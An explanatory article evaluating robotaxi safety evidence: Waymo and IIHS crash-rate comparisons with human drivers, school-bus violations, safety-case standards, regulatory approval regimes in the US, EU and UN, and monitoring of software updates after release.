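Waymo gets its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, it divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet, while a collision involving a Waymo car usually involves only one. It leaves out freeways, and it gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human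 injury rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police.

That last correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate is about 2.56 and the reduction is still 74 percent.

The table gives injury crashes for six types, with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

| Crash type | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
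| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

#### An independent check

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made their own comparison of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers, using data through 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of hundreds of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

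The estimates agree less closely in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used a wider urban area, didn't weight the busiest streets and didn't correct for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer Waymo crashes, so their estimated reduction is still 76 percent, compared with Waymo's 90 percent, but it is based on only about five crashes. The choice of benchmark is now a larger source of doubt than the number of miles, at least for injuries.

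Small crash counts limit what the study can show about particular dangers. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists, based on only three crashes, was 19 percent above that of human drivers, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower than theirs to more than three times as high.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish their miles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

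A car that brakes needlessly could also produce this pattern, because other drivers would run into it. Jang finds no sign of that in the share of cars that were stationary when hit, which was 52 percent for driverless cars and 65 percent for human-driven ones. But a car hit while braking is still moving, so those figures don't rule out needless braking.

#### Objections and replies

Many Waymo cars are empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. In Jang's sample, 28 percent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 44 percent when the driverless car had an occupant and 66 percent for human drivers. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car. It adds that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent, and that deployment doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside. Even if all Waymo's crashes injured people at the rate for occupied cars, its injury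 rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, 72 percent below the human benchmark.

Waymo compares its cars with a human average that includes drunk drivers and old cars, saying that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel, so how Waymo compares with them is still unknown.

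The evidence has a significant gap because it excludes freeways, which account for about a quarter of human driving, according to Gizmodo. Excluding them for both Waymo and human drivers makes the comparison fair, but the results can't show how safe Waymo's cars are at freeway speeds.

Crash counts also leave out indirect harm from stopped cars. During a power outage in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). If a stopped car delays an ambulance, these counts don't include any resulting harm to the patient.

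The evidence on deaths is still weak. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than expected (3 rather than 58), but it doesn't list deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small. The IIHS data imply that human drivers on comparable streets are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about one over the study's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, they would have about six. If Waymo had two over that distance, a count that low would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time at the human rate.

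Taken together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers have. They don't apply to Tesla or any other company.

### A good average with a bad habit

Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who criticized Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, accepts that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but doesn't think that is enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a country where road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk hit by a car running a red light. Few people would call that system safe. He calls repeated incidents with something in common, such as flooded roads or closed lanes, "risk hot spots".

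School buses are a real example. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rule perhaps ten times as often as people do. Suppose a car meets a loading bus every 10,000 miles, people illegally pass one in 1,000 of these buses, Waymo's cars pass one in 100, and one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would pass about 271 buses instead of 27, and the expected number of injured children would rise by about 0.02, which is too small to notice beside 841 fewer injury crashes.

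The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Stopping for three hours on each of 180 school days would take the cars off the road for about 6 percent of the year. If riders went back to ordinary cars during those hours, Waymo's own figures imply three or four more injury crashes over the 21 million miles it has driven in Austin, far more than the bus violations would be expected to cause. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid buses. Either of these narrower measures would have been better, because it would have protected the children without stopping the service.

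### The safety case

A crash record covers only what has already happened, so a company needs another way to judge the next version of its software. It can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions.

For the flooded roads specified earlier, the main claim might be that the car doesn't enter water of unknown depth. Three smaller claims support it: the perception system reports standing water from at least 60 metres away, it reports the depth as unknown when it can't measure it, and the planner then stops the car. Each claim needs its own evidence and assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake on a wet road. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. For example, if the evidence for the first smaller claim is 300 test scenes without a miss, the miss rate could still be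 1 percent, and a fleet that encounters 100 floods a month could enter one every month.

Three standards set out what such an argument should cover:

- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see through fog. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they haven't thought of, and justify the risk that remains.
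- UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of a vehicle without a driver. For perception, it covers the kinds of object the system must distinguish, its misses and false alarms, and the measurements that would show after release that a claim was wrong.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles. It adds requirements for data, such as showing that the training and test sets match the conditions in which the car will drive.

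None of these standards sets a maximum miss rate, so the developer has to choose a target and defend it. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that industry standards focus on known hazards and still rely on assumptions made for vehicles with a human supervisor.

Waymo has a safety case and reviews each software release against its own criteria, yet a release in September 2025 made its cars pass stopped school buses. A safety case is most useful when it states in advance which observations would refute it and what the company will do if they occur, because otherwise a team can always add an argument for continuing to operate.

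### Who has to approve it

The United States doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a defect. No federal test covers whether a driverless car can recognize a pedestrian. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and mirrors, so a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption. Amazon's Zoox obtained one in the summer of 2026. Bode (2026), in *robotaxis*, reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin violate the standards. States can also require permits, as California does.

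The European Union requires approval before fully automated vehicles can be used. Under a 2022 regulation, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety argument, audit its procedures and run tests. The regulation includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Proving that a vehicle meets this target by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, so in practice approval has to rest on the safety argument and simulations.

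The UN vehicle forum writes rules that many countries, though not the United States, apply directly. Its Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping on highways and uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for the system. That benchmark is closer to Koopman's standard than an average is. The forum has also drafted a broader regulation for driverless systems that centers on a safety case.

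Medicine is stricter in some ways. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the argument that a drug company can't excuse a death in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve software that reads medical images before it can be sold.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a system that decides from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes needs to see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it against targets fixed in advance. The system had to be right for over 85 percent of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and over 82.5 percent of those without it. It was right for 87 percent and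 91 percent.

The trial needed only 819 patients because about a quarter of them had the disease. Fatal crashes are so rare that a similar trial would be impossible for cars. Most imaging software doesn't go through one either, since a company can usually get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### After release

Every update raises the question of whether the system is still safe enough. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove about a third of its total in the first half of 2026. Those recent miles weaken the objection that its record reflects old software, but they provide little evidence about an update released last week.

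Injury crashes are too rare to reveal a bad update quickly. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 550,000 miles a day and has an injury crash about every three days. If a company first installs an update on a tenth of such a fleet, and the update doubles the crash rate, it would expect about seven injury crashes in 100 days instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Tracking specific violations, such as passing a school bus while it is loading, is a better way to detect a bad update. If cars normally do this in one of every 10,000 encounters, three violations in the first 2,000 encounters would happen by chance only about once in 900 times, and the company should withdraw the update that day.

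Regulators differ in how they treat software updates. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the tests each must pass, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each one. UN rules require vehicle manufacturers to manage updates through an audited process and to seek a new approval if a change affects what the authorities approved. In the United States, a company can change overnight how its driverless cars perceive and drive, without federal permission.

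Outsiders also lack the data to monitor driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then read them by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want every company to report its driverless miles by month and location, and they want reports to distinguish a remote person who steers from one who answers questions. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot work out how often other companies' cars crash.
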